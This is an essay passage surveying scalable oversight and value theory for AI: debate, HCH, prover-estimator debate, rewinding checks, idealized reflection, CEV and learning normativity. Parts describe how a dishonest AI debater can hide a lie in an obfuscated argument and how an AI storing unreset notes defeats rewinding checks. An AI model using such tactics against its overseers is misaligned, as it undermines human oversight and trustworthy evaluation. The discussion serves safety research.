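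In *debate*, two AI systems argue about the answer and a human judge examines only one path through the tree. One system, Alice, gives an answer and the sub-answers that support it. The other, Bob, chooses a sub-answer to challenge. Alice supports it with further sub-answers, and they continue until they reach a question that the judge can settle directly. In the ten-level tree, they go through ten questions instead of 1.1 billion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long and complex change to a program, where the debaters might narrow their disagreement until the judge only has to check which version of a software library is in use.

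Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with little time can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an enormous amount of time. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the method also requires the two debaters to be equally able and one of them to be truthful. Developers can expect one to be truthful only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be the case for every subject.

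A dishonest debater can make a lie very hard to refute. In an example that Brown-Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work by Beth Barnes, Alice claims that a huge number x is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. In a simplified version, she divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor of x. One of these ten claims is false. Bob can quickly test whether x is prime, so he knows that Alice is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. If Bob chooses a range at random, he has a one in ten chance of challenging the false claim, and after three rounds the chance that he has picked the false claim every time is one in a thousand.

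This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments with debate. One way to avoid the problem is to make Alice write out her whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge every part. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to produce or read the whole argument.

HCH would get the right answer in this example. Its full tree would include a copy of Hugh who tried dividing x by the smaller prime, and his result would reach the top. So a debate can approve an answer that HCH would reject. If HCH counts as the stronger evaluator, this is an evaluator-relative failure of debate. But nobody could discover it by running HCH, because for a number of the size used in cryptography, the tree would need more copies of Hugh than there are atoms in the universe.

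### What the proofs guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose new rules under which Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to choose a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the prime number example, Bob can say that each of the ten claims has a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't find the false claim either, so she will probably choose a true one, and Bob's probability will be off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little.

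They prove that an honest Alice can always earn at least a certain reward, and that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low average reward using not much more computing power than she does. An honest Alice needs an argument whose parts she can answer and whose conclusion is *stable*. A conclusion is ρ-stable if it changes with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

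A conclusion that needs 100 correct sub-answers has ρ = 100. If each is wrong 1% of the time and no two are wrong together, the conclusion is wrong every time. By contrast, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies favour it, and two-thirds of them do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate ρ = 4 for this conclusion. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, even if the studies' errors are correlated.

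An honest Alice can count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. For d = 3, this is 1/256 if ρ = 4 and one in a hundred million if ρ = 100. To hold a dishonest Alice below such a small reward, Bob has to be very precise, and the proof allows him computing effort that grows with the inverse square of his permitted error. Correct but fragile arguments will therefore lose under these rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules can't distinguish them from fragile arguments that are false. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because they had defined stability incorrectly, a mistake that three of them found and corrected.

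Chen and colleagues use only one AI system, which may be dishonest. This can't work for every problem. If an answer depends on a million human judgments and would change if any one of them did, nobody can check it by asking for only a few. Their method for handling human judgments therefore requires the answer to be *robust*, meaning that it stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgments change.

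Suppose ε is 1%, and the system submits a million judgments that it claims a person would make, along with a false answer that follows from them. Because the true answer is robust, more than 10,000 of these judgments must differ from the person's real ones. A checker who asks the person 300 randomly chosen questions from the million will find at least one difference about 95% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The rest of the method ensures that the system derived its answer from the judgments it submitted, without the checker having to repeat the whole calculation.

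In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work such checks take by returning the AI to a saved state after each question. The AI then can't adjust one reply to fit another, because it doesn't remember the other questions. The method fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset. In their test, a small program that recognises handwritten digits replaced the human judge. The checker typically consulted this program about 76 times, even for a calculation that used 67 million of the program's judgments.

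These results help developers make sure that an answer follows from a person's judgments, but they don't show that the judgments are right. Zhang and colleagues observe that the proofs for debate and for a single AI system treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If Hugh believes that soft clay can support a bridge pier, an answer based on that belief counts as correct. A robust answer stays the same when a small fraction of Hugh's judgments are mistaken, even if all his copies share the mistakes. Robustness gives no protection if the mistakes are common or if the answer depends on a few crucial judgments.

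*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, tries to extend this protection to debate. It assumes that people are wrong about an unknown set of questions, making up at most a fraction ε of the total. Bob may overrule the human judge on up to that fraction of questions, and Alice wins only if her argument still holds after he does.

Whether the assumption holds depends on which questions we count. People might be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally face, while trained debaters steer every debate towards those questions. One commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers. The reply suggested comparing people's answers with those of larger and more expert teams, or raising ε until the system stops being useful, then lowering it slightly. The first method requires a better evaluator,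 which nobody has at the top of the hierarchy. The second method shows which values of ε keep the system useful, but doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues instead treat a statement as true or false regardless of what the human checker thinks, and they allow the checker to make mistakes. In their example, an organiser looks for clashes in a conference schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements. If any bad schedule breaks at least 5% of the requirements, a bad schedule has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 checks. But if the organiser wrongly sees a clash in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 59 only about 55% of the time. Extra checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. The model leaves out statements without a definite truth value, so it can't settle whether moral questions have answers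 independent of the judge.

### Whether HCH defines success or restates the question

HCH with a limited depth specifies an output for every question, but its definition doesn't show that this output is the right standard. For bridges it isn't, because a billion copies of an engineer who never thought of the storm would approve design D2. HCH is at best an evidential standard there.

If HCH's verdict is what makes an answer right, a view more tempting for moral questions than for others, then the right answer depends on whose copies form the tree. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a tree of their own copies, and someone asks whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend. Anna's tree answers yes and Ben's answers no. Both trees fit the definition of HCH equally well, and each might confirm its own verdict if asked to check it. A tree made of copies of a fanatic would also fit the definition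 and might also approve of itself.

Christiano hoped that systems based on HCH would reflect a person's enlightened judgment, at least when the person is "suitably prudent and wise". This condition would exclude the fanatic. But to decide whether Anna or Ben is wise about promises, we need some of the moral judgment that HCH was supposed to provide. Wright found the same problem with requiring a moral judge to be morally suitable. As a definition of success, HCH therefore replaces the question "What is the right answer?" with "Whose copies would give it, with how much time and what instructions?" The second question may be easier to investigate, but nobody can answer it without some other idea of what makes an answer right.

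Supporters often defend HCH's verdicts by comparing it to one person thinking for a very long time, with the copies doing the work that the person would have done alone. The comparison depends on factored cognition. It also assumes that such long deliberation would be trustworthy, but a person who thought alone for ten thousand years might lose their mind. HCH has an advantage here because each copy thinks only briefly and stays recognisably Hugh.

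Another reason is that Hugh himself approves every step, which gives HCH some authority for him that it wouldn't have for a stranger. But he approves each step separately, and as in the example of 100 sub-answers, steps that are each 99% reliable can lead to a conclusion that is usually wrong. He might also reject the conclusion if he could see the whole argument.

The proofs about debate support a narrower claim. If Hugh judges simple questions well, and the argument is stable or robust, AI systems can use his judgments to answer questions he couldn't answer alone. That would be very useful in engineering or mathematics, where people can often check simple judgments in other ways. In ethics, people may disagree about even the simplest questions, and a bigger tree gives them no new way to settle those disagreements.

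Christiano's remaining argument was that HCH had few rivals. This is a good reason to use HCH while looking for something better, but not to think that an answer is right because HCH would give it.

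## Idealized reflection as the final evaluator

HCH gives a person an enormous amount of help but leaves their outlook as it is. Philosophers have more often imagined improving the person who judges. People sometimes look back on things they wanted and think they wouldn't have wanted them if they had known more, been less angry or thought for longer. A family of theories builds on this experience, holding that what is good for a person depends on what they would want after all such improvements.

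*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, objects to the simplest rival theory, on which something is right for a person if they approve of it now. That theory would make everyone infallible about morality, leaving nobody anything to learn and making reflection pointless. Wittgenstein's diarist had the same problem, because whatever seemed right to him was right. If an improved judge sets the standard instead, ordinary people can be wrong, but the improved judge still can't be.

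### The definition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls the general view *idealizing subjectivism*. Slightly simplified, it holds that

X is good for a person A if and only if, and because, A would endorse X after a suitable idealization procedure.

An *idealization procedure* is a specified way of improving a judge, for example by giving the judge more information or time, or by making the judge more coherent. "Endorse" can mean desire, approve, choose or have another favourable attitude, and versions of the view differ on which attitude matters.

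The words "and because" make the idealized judge a constitutive standard. They rule out the view that friendship, for example, is valuable regardless of what anyone thinks of it and that every fully informed person would recognise its value.

Carlsmith gives several examples of mistakes that the view can explain. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. Francene would rather holiday in New York than San Francisco, in San Francisco than Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than New York. If she pays £10 for each swap, after three swaps she has her original ticket and £30 less. Harriet sadistically wants a colleague to suffer, but wishes she didn't want this.

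We can call all three mistaken by their own standards, but they need different kinds of improvement. Alfred needs to learn a fact, Francene has to give up one of her preferences, and Harriet has to side with one of her wishes against the other. These differences create problems for the view later.

### What the main versions idealize

Roderick Firth proposed one of the best-known versions in 1952, as a theory of moral right and wrong rather than of any one person's good. In his theory, an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them all at once, has no personal stake or particular attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because including it would have made the definition circular.

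Most later versions idealize the person whose good is in question. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces these versions to John Stuart Mill's suggestion that the better of two experiences is the one preferred by people who know both. In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, the person repeatedly considers the relevant facts as vividly as possible, and the desires that survive count toward their good. For example, a man who has avoided dogs since one bit him at age four might lose the aversion if he often pictured how friendly most dogs are.

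Peter Railton's 1986 version turns the fully informed self into an adviser. On this view, a person's good is what the adviser would want the actual, less informed person to want. The change matters because the two may need different things. A fully informed version of a tourist has no use for a map, but would want the actual tourist to carry one.

David Lewis's 1989 theory idealizes imagination. He holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we imagined it as fully and accurately as possible. To value something, on his account, is to want to want it. Sobel points out that Lewis's judge needs perfect powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

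### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the same idea to the goals of a very powerful AI. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is actually in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposes that the AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. He describes it in a series of clauses:

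- *Knew more.* If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would ask for box B.
- *Thought faster.* This also covers thinking more intelligently. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.
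- *Had grown up farther together.* People form their values in company, so the AI shouldn't work out what each person would conclude alone in a padded cell.
- *Converges* and *coheres.* The AI acts where it can predict the improved wishes and they agree. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.
- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* People's own wishes also determine which of their desires the AI should take into account.

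Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred's improved self might turn out many different ways. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would readily agree if the distance were short, but would find his own volition incomprehensible if it were long.

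Yudkowsky thinks that the more distant people's future selves are from who they are today, the less weight their wishes should get, and that their support for an action should lose weight faster than their objections. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. He later decided that rules like this one might not belong in the AI's initial design, because they could make the design too hard to change.

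He also saw the process as a starting point. If it worked, humanity's volition might replace it with a better way of working out volitions, or with something else. But as he puts it, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," so somebody has to choose the process that runs first.

### Why improve a judge who can't be wrong?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that idealizing subjectivists have no good reason to idealize. As Sobel presents the argument, we put a fresh battery in a watch so that it will show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right, and a fresh battery wouldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, it makes sense to inform and calm a judge who is trying to discover what is good. But if the judge's approval is what makes things good, informing and calming the judge can't make that approval more accurate.

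One answer is that idealized desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that a theory needs more support than matching the answers people already accept. Another answer is that people already behave like idealizers, since they try to imagine their options vividly before deciding. In Enoch's view, they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to get right. His argument doesn't affect theorists who openly propose to replace the ordinary idea of value with a similar one. Sobel notes that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories this way.

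Sobel's own reply is that the improvements do have something to get right, which is what the options are like. Someone who wants to find out which flavour of ice cream they like best might cleanse their palate between samples, taste each one when equally hungry and vary the order. These steps make sense even if only their own liking decides which flavour is their favourite, because they ensure that the person is reacting to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used earlier.

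Sobel thinks the same holds for larger choices. A woman may desperately want to marry her school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she imagines it, which isn't the one she would get. A desire she would keep if she had accurate information is more truly a desire for its object, so a subjectivist has a reason to prefer it without appealing to any independent fact about what is good for her.

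This seems right about information. It explains Alfred's mistake, since he wants a happy puppy and there is no puppy, but not Harriet's, since she may know exactly how her colleague would suffer and still want it. Sobel's argument therefore supports requiring accurate information, but not the other improvements that idealizers often add, such as calm, coherence or becoming more like the person one wishes to be. Dorsey complains that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

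Idealizers could give Enoch another reply by comparing idealization to the cleaning of the old kilogram prototype. Metrologists cleaned the prototype by a fixed method before they used it, to keep the unit stable and not to make the prototype more accurate. Idealizers could say that they also want a stable standard, since passing moods are a poor guide to life. But a fanatic may have values as stable as those of a good person, so stability doesn't show which judge to choose.

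### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Sobel's defence requires a judge who knows what every option would be like. In the 1990s he, Connie Rosati and others had doubted that such a judge was possible. One of Sobel's examples was a person's first kiss. To compare all the first kisses they might have had, a judge would have to experience each one as somebody who had never kissed anyone, which they could no longer do after the first.

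Wiping the judge's memory between kisses would solve only part of the problem. To compare the kisses, the judge has to get all the memories back, and will then recall each kiss as someone who has had hundreds. Comparing whole lives raises the same difficulty. Part of what it is like to live in unquestioning faith is never having seriously doubted, and a judge who also knows firsthand what it is like to be a sceptic can't have that experience. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible, but he acknowledged that his reply to Enoch left such criticisms unanswered.

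The order in which a judge learns things may also matter. Suppose Leah gives altruism a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (complete selfishness) to 1 (complete altruism), and then reads two books. A novel that glorifies self-interest halves the weight, and a famine doctor's memoir moves it halfway to 1. If she reads the novel first, the weight falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. If she reads the memoir first, it rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. She has the same information in both cases, but she ends up more altruistic than she started in the first and less altruistic in the second.

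More reading doesn't necessarily help. If Leah keeps rereading the books in turn, her weight ends up alternating between one-third and two-thirds, so there is no final value for a theory to use. If each rereading had half the effect of the previous one, her weight would settle at about 0.57 if she started with the novel and about 0.43 if she started with the memoir. Many idealizers accept that this dependence on order, called *path dependence*, could happen to a real person. They still have to say which of the two fully informed Leahs determines what is good for her.

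### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith thinks people imagine the fully informed self as much too familiar. Someone who had all the information would need a vastly larger mind. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and calls him "galaxy Joe".

Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world. It is full of complex patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrored machines, and it computes something humans have no concept for. He can't explain its appeal, though he suggests it is a bit like happiness. It probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be an enormous mistake.

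If galaxy Joe is the right idealization, his attitudes determine what is good for Carlsmith, so he is correct by definition. But it's hard not to wonder whether something went wrong on the way from Carlsmith to galaxy Joe. There is no evaluator above galaxy Joe to check, and he and Carlsmith share no values they could use to settle the matter. Carlsmith adds that few people would ask a galaxy-brained version of their dog whether to put the dog down, and he wonders why humans should be different.

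The same doubt arises on a smaller scale. A novel might regularly turn its readers into egoists without containing any false statements or bad logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too could regard it as brainwashing or as a lesson she needs, and she knows she would call it a lesson after reading it. One test for brainwashing is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content, as a drug or hypnotic pattern might. But people become attached to their home town in much the same way, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few would call that brainwashing. The novel might also work only because of what it says, in which case it would not count as brainwashing under this test.

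Having someone from the present check the result also has problems. Yudkowsky considered appointing a *Last Judge*, a broad-minded person who would look at the future the AI proposed and answer only yes or no. He then imagined showing America in 2000 to Americans from 1800, and supposed that even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people. A Last Judge might therefore reject a future either because it was terrible or because it was better than the judge could understand.

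### Three ways to choose the procedure

Idealizing subjectivists need a way to distinguish genuine idealization from brainwashing. Yudkowsky jokes that somebody could replace Fred with a potted plant, read meaning into its waving leaves and call the result Fred's volition. Idealizing subjectivists can't settle the matter by choosing the procedure that most reliably tracks an independent truth, because on their view there is no such truth to track.

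The problem wouldn't arise for a robot with its goal written in one part of its program. Engineers could make the robot better informed and check that the goal stayed the same, but they wouldn't need idealization to find out what the robot valued. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such separate part, and that their values, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together. Idealization therefore has to produce a definite set of values from this mixture. He considers three ways to choose the idealization procedure.

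One way is to choose it *without reference to the person's attitudes*. Full information is the best candidate, because a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world. But facts may not settle conflicts between values. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Giovanni has three beliefs:

1. He must not let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
2. He may buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
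3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

He has to give up at least one of these, and he could know everything about suits, children and charities without knowing which.

A fuller procedure would have to specify how the judge should decide, for instance by preferring simple principles or by trusting his strongest intuitions. Scientists may have good reason to prefer simple theories if the truth in science is often simple, but that reason doesn't apply to a subject without an independent truth. The procedure would also have to justify making the judge calm rather than passionate, or especially empathetic. Carlsmith concludes that such choices involve value judgments that the facts can't justify.

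Another way to choose the procedure is to use *the person's actual attitudes*. If Giovanni trusts calm, simple reasoning, his procedure should be calm and simple. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were draws on present wishes in this way. But a person's views about how to reflect may conflict, just as their views about what to value do. Telling them to resolve the conflict in the best way doesn't help, because they have no settled view of which way is best.

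Relying on actual attitudes also gives a person's views about reflection an odd authority, because they are the standard for all the person's other values and are not subject to any standard themselves. This makes the person infallible about how to reflect, much as the simplest theory made everyone infallible about morality. But if Leah's favourite way of reflecting led her to abandon something she cherished, she might reasonably blame the method. And some people would choose to fix their beliefs early and avoid all evidence against them, which most idealizers would want to call a bad choice.

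One could reply that such people wouldn't choose that procedure if they were better informed. The remaining option is then to use *the person's idealized attitudes* and define the right procedure as the one they would choose after idealization. This definition must also specify which idealization to use. If that is again the one they would choose after idealization, the definition is circular.

A procedure could break the circle by being *self-ratifying*, meaning that it approves itself when people use it to judge itself. But this test is too easy to pass. Suppose Leah could spend ten years in any of three ways:

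| Ten years of | What she comes to value most | What she then considers the best way to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing about moral philosophy | Fairness | Arguing about moral philosophy |
| Silence in a monastery | Detachment | Silence in a monastery |
| Bliss in an experience machine | Pleasure | Bliss in an experience machine |

All three are self-ratifying, and they lead to different values. Anyone who comes to care most about fairness has a reason to approve of whatever taught them to, and the same is true of detachment and pleasure. Carlsmith points out that someone who brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. *Reflective endorsement*, meaning approval that survives a person's further reflection, therefore shows little by itself, because the procedure may also have shaped the reflection.

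Combining actual and idealized attitudes doesn't obviously help. Suppose we define what is good for Carlsmith as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. He would ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or another team checking the checkers. HCH required similar choices about depth and time. Someone building a real system can stop when the money runs out, but a definition of what is good should have a reason to stop where it does, and Carlsmith can't find one.

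### Convergence and agreement on what to reject

This would matter much less if the different procedures led to the same conclusions. Leah might learn the same things in the monastery as in the philosophy seminar, and the order of her reading might stop mattering if she read widely enough. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen, and nobody has shown that it wouldn't, but he guesses that an individual's conclusions depend a fair amount on where their thinking starts.

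Convergence might not be fully reassuring either. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. His idealized selves would then all agree. An idealizing subjectivist may be unable to call this a disaster, because on this view their shared verdict defines what is good for Carlsmith.

A more modest defence tolerates vagueness. Some people are bald even though nobody can specify how many hairs a person must lose to become bald. Similarly, some things could be good for Carlsmith even if no exact procedure defines his good, provided that the reasonable candidate procedures mostly give the same results.

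A person's idealized versions may agree most about what to reject. Carlsmith doubts that any remotely plausible idealized version of himself would want him to devote his life to eating bricks or torturing cats. We could turn this into a rule that something is a mistake for a person if every plausible idealized version of them rejects it. Suppose Carlsmith's plausible idealized versions disagree about whether he should become a musician, a doctor or a monk, but all reject a life of eating bricks. The rule wouldn't settle which career he should choose, but under it a life of eating bricks would be a mistake, even if he were determined to live that way.

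This is probably the best use of idealization as a standard. It also fits Yudkowsky's preference for weighting a "no" more heavily than a "yes". A standard that rules out only some disasters could still help people designing an AI. But the rule depends on which versions count as plausible. If someone includes a Carlsmith who has been through a brick-loving cult, the ten are no longer unanimous. To exclude him, we have to judge that the cult distorted his values, which is the kind of judgment the procedure was supposed to supply. This may not matter much in extreme cases like this one, because nearly everyone would exclude him.

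### A heuristic or a placeholder

A commenter under Carlsmith's essay agreed that idealization doesn't work as a definition of goodness but called it a useful heuristic. The commenter appears to be Paul Christiano, since Carlsmith's reply credits him with a detailed proposal from 2012. He thinks the heuristic matters most when people are poorly placed to work out what is good, for example because they are busy preventing a catastrophe. They might then describe a safer, calmer situation and defer to the people who would be in it, including about how to improve it further. He expects the heuristic to lose its value once the most obvious problems are solved and only the hard questions remain.

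Idealization used as a heuristic avoids much of the circularity problem, because people only need a judge they have reason to trust more than themselves. If Leah is tired, she can leave a decision until tomorrow without claiming that whatever she decides then is right by definition. But she needs an independent reason to trust tomorrow's judgment, such as having regretted decisions she made late at night, and nobody has comparable experience of deferring to galaxy Joe.

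Another commenter, apparently Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI, suggested that idealizing subjectivism might be an interim view until somebody works out what morality really is. He compared it to saying that what you should believe about mathematics and science depends on what an idealized version of you would believe. This now seems a roundabout account of either subject, but it might have been adequate when people understood them less.

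Carlsmith replied that he had once defended the view in a similar way. If values exist independently and careful reflection always finds them, then reflecting leads to the truth. If values exist but reflection sometimes misses them, reflecting is still the best anyone can do. And if reflection creates values, it can't miss them. So it looked safe to reflect first and leave the question of what values are for later. He has become less confident in this because it assumes that each person already has a definite way of reflecting, which his essay led him to doubt.

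### Choosing a standard

Suppose Carlsmith has all the information there is and asks himself what he should do. According to one simple version of the view, he should do whatever he would do with full information. He already has full information, so he has to ask what he would do now. But he would try to do what he should, which is what he was asking in the first place.

He can escape by making a choice, which would then be the right one according to this version of the view. But he can't make the choice by looking up what his idealized self would do, because he is that self. Carlsmith concludes that some choices create a standard instead of conforming to one. He thinks people have to make such choices throughout reflection, not only once they know all the facts. For example, they have to choose which books to trust and what kind of person to become.

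One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed to think that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can simply refuse. If he would become a Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. On this view, idealized selves are advisers. Carlsmith often imagines a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere, observe every life and take unlimited time to think. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. But he trusts the ghost less as he imagines it becoming stranger and cleverer, and at some point deferring to it becomes a decision to adopt its values rather than a way of discovering his own.

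This leaves less room for error than most idealizers hoped. Carlsmith can still be wrong about how to get what he values, as Alfred was with his puppy, but he accepts that a choice that creates a standard is in a sense infallible. This is close to the simplest theory, that whatever a person approves of is right for them. He admits that he hasn't fully worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, though he notes that people aren't indifferent about it, as they would be between two identical bales of hay. One commenter added that a person choosing advisers already has a history, so the choice is never neutral, and that different advisers would recommend different ways of choosing advisers.

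Individual choice also seems unable to settle what an AI should do for everyone, since people may choose differently. Yudkowsky acknowledges that leaving things to humanity is itself a decision the programmers make, and that different starting processes may lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He says he would accept any end point that gave people a nice place to live. But since each is best by its own standard, somebody would have to judge independently of those standards which ones meet this condition.

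## Doing without a final evaluator

HCH and idealized reflection each place one judge above all the others, and each needs a further standard for choosing that judge. Some writers have tried to do without a highest judge. The philosopher Susan Haack compares reasoning to solving a crossword, in which no clue outranks the rest. A solver erases an answer when a crossing word doesn't fit, and may restore it if the crossing word turns out to be wrong. If evaluation works like this, every judgment, principle and method is open to correction by the others.

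### Reflective equilibrium

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that the rules people reason by and the particular inferences they make justify each other. People change a rule when it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to change. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was a good one.

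Rawls applied the same method to justice in *A Theory of Justice*. A person starts with *considered judgments*, moral judgments they make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that fit them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, the person may revise either one. Rawls called the state in which the judgments and principles fit together *reflective equilibrium*.

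Moral beliefs can fit together in more than one way, and unlike a crossword, they may have no setter who knows the solution. Carlsmith's Giovanni believes that he must save a drowning child, that he may buy a suit instead of saving a distant one, and that the two cases don't differ morally. He can consistently hold any two of these beliefs but not all three, so he can reach equilibrium by giving up any one of them. He might start donating, decide that distance matters, or conclude that he may let the child drown.

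He could adopt the rule of giving up whichever belief he holds least firmly. If he holds the three with firmness 9, 6 and 7 out of 10, he gives up the second and stops buying suits. But if he had first heard a persuasive lecture on special duties to people nearby, the third belief might have dropped to 5, and he would have given that up instead and kept buying suits. The rule is also a principle, so he could revise it too, perhaps in favour of trusting simple theories over strong feelings. He needs something other than coherence to choose between these equilibria, because they are all coherent.

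Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made a related objection to Goodman in 1980. Many people believe that after a long run of reds at roulette, black is due. They may accept both this general rule and every inference that follows from it, in perfect equilibrium, and still be wrong. Playing roulette won't quickly correct the belief either, because betting on black after a run of reds loses money no faster than any other even-money bet.

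Rawls wanted people to compare their views with the serious rival theories and the arguments for them, which should expose some mistakes of this kind. He left open whether everyone who did this would reach the same views.

### Learning a norm that nobody can state

In 2020, Demski proposed that AI systems should learn what people want roughly the way children learn correct English. He calls this *learning normativity*, and *Pointing at Normativity* collects his posts on the subject.

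He considers several things that might determine correct usage. The rules linguists have stated are incomplete and have exceptions. Existing texts contain typos, and a child has to learn to discount mistakes. The verdicts of fluent speakers come closest, but speakers make mistakes about usage too and often withdraw a verdict. For example, someone who says "between you and I" may give it up on hearing the rule against it, or may decide that the rule is silly. Rules, texts and verdicts are all good evidence of correct usage, but none of them is final, and nearly everyone still learns their first language.

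A commenter suggested that the difficulty comes from language changing, and that if French stopped changing, the Académie Française could probably write down a good set of rules for it. Demski replied that even then, people couldn't state all the rules and would make mistakes about the ones they could state.

In a 2021 review, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman raise a harder problem, which is that a language has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists follow different standards for handling facts, and novelists' standards vary by genre. A system with superhuman command of English would then be better than people at many separate tasks without being closer to one ideal. This weakens the analogy as a reason to hope that learning will converge on one answer, but it matters less if the analogy is only meant to show that people can learn standards without an authoritative judge.

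Demski turned the analogy into a list of requirements for AI systems. The main ones are:

- *No perfect loss function.* A loss function is a formula that scores how far a system is from doing what its designers want. Demski expects optimization to exploit the faults in any fixed formula. Designers can have the system learn the formula from people, but then the method of learning needs a formula of its own, and so on upwards. He wants the system to keep learning at every level.
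- *No perfect feedback.* Any single piece of feedback may be wrong, and people should be able to tell the system how sure they are.
- *Reinterpretable feedback.* The system can change its mind about what earlier feedback meant. It might start by taking instructions literally and later learn to ask why someone chose those words.
- *Whole-process feedback.* People can criticise how the system reached an answer, and no part of the system is exempt, including the part that deals with criticism.

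The last requirement rules out the most obvious design, a separate overseer that inspects the reasoning of everything else. Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out that the overseer itself would have no oversight.

Criticism of one hypothesis also has to lower the system's confidence in similar ones. Suppose a system is considering ten equally likely hypotheses about what people want, and three of them are variations on a plan to manipulate its users. If a user spots and deletes one of the three, the standard rules of probability divide its 10% equally among the remaining nine, so the other two manipulative hypotheses rise from 10% each to about 11%. The user wanted to warn the system about manipulation in general, but has made it slightly more confident in the variations that nobody spotted.

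### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's attempt to meet these requirements starts from a *quantilizer*, a deliberately limited optimizer. It uses a value function, which scores options, and a "safe" distribution of options that are rarely disastrous. It ranks the options by value and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose a city has 10,000 ordinary bridge designs, one of which would be catastrophic. An optimizer that takes the top-scoring design may pick that one. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the best 100, so its chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 100. If a fraction c of the safe distribution is catastrophic, the risk is at most c/q, because catastrophes can make up at most that share of the top q. This guarantee holds however bad the value function is, but it depends entirely on the safe distribution.

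Demski wanted the system to learn the value function, the safe distribution and q as well. In his first version, the quantilizer selects question-answering systems, each of which can answer users' questions and also estimates all three. The quantilizer takes a value function from one system, a safe distribution from a second and a value of q from a third, and uses them to choose a new system. The systems it chooses supply the inputs for the next round.

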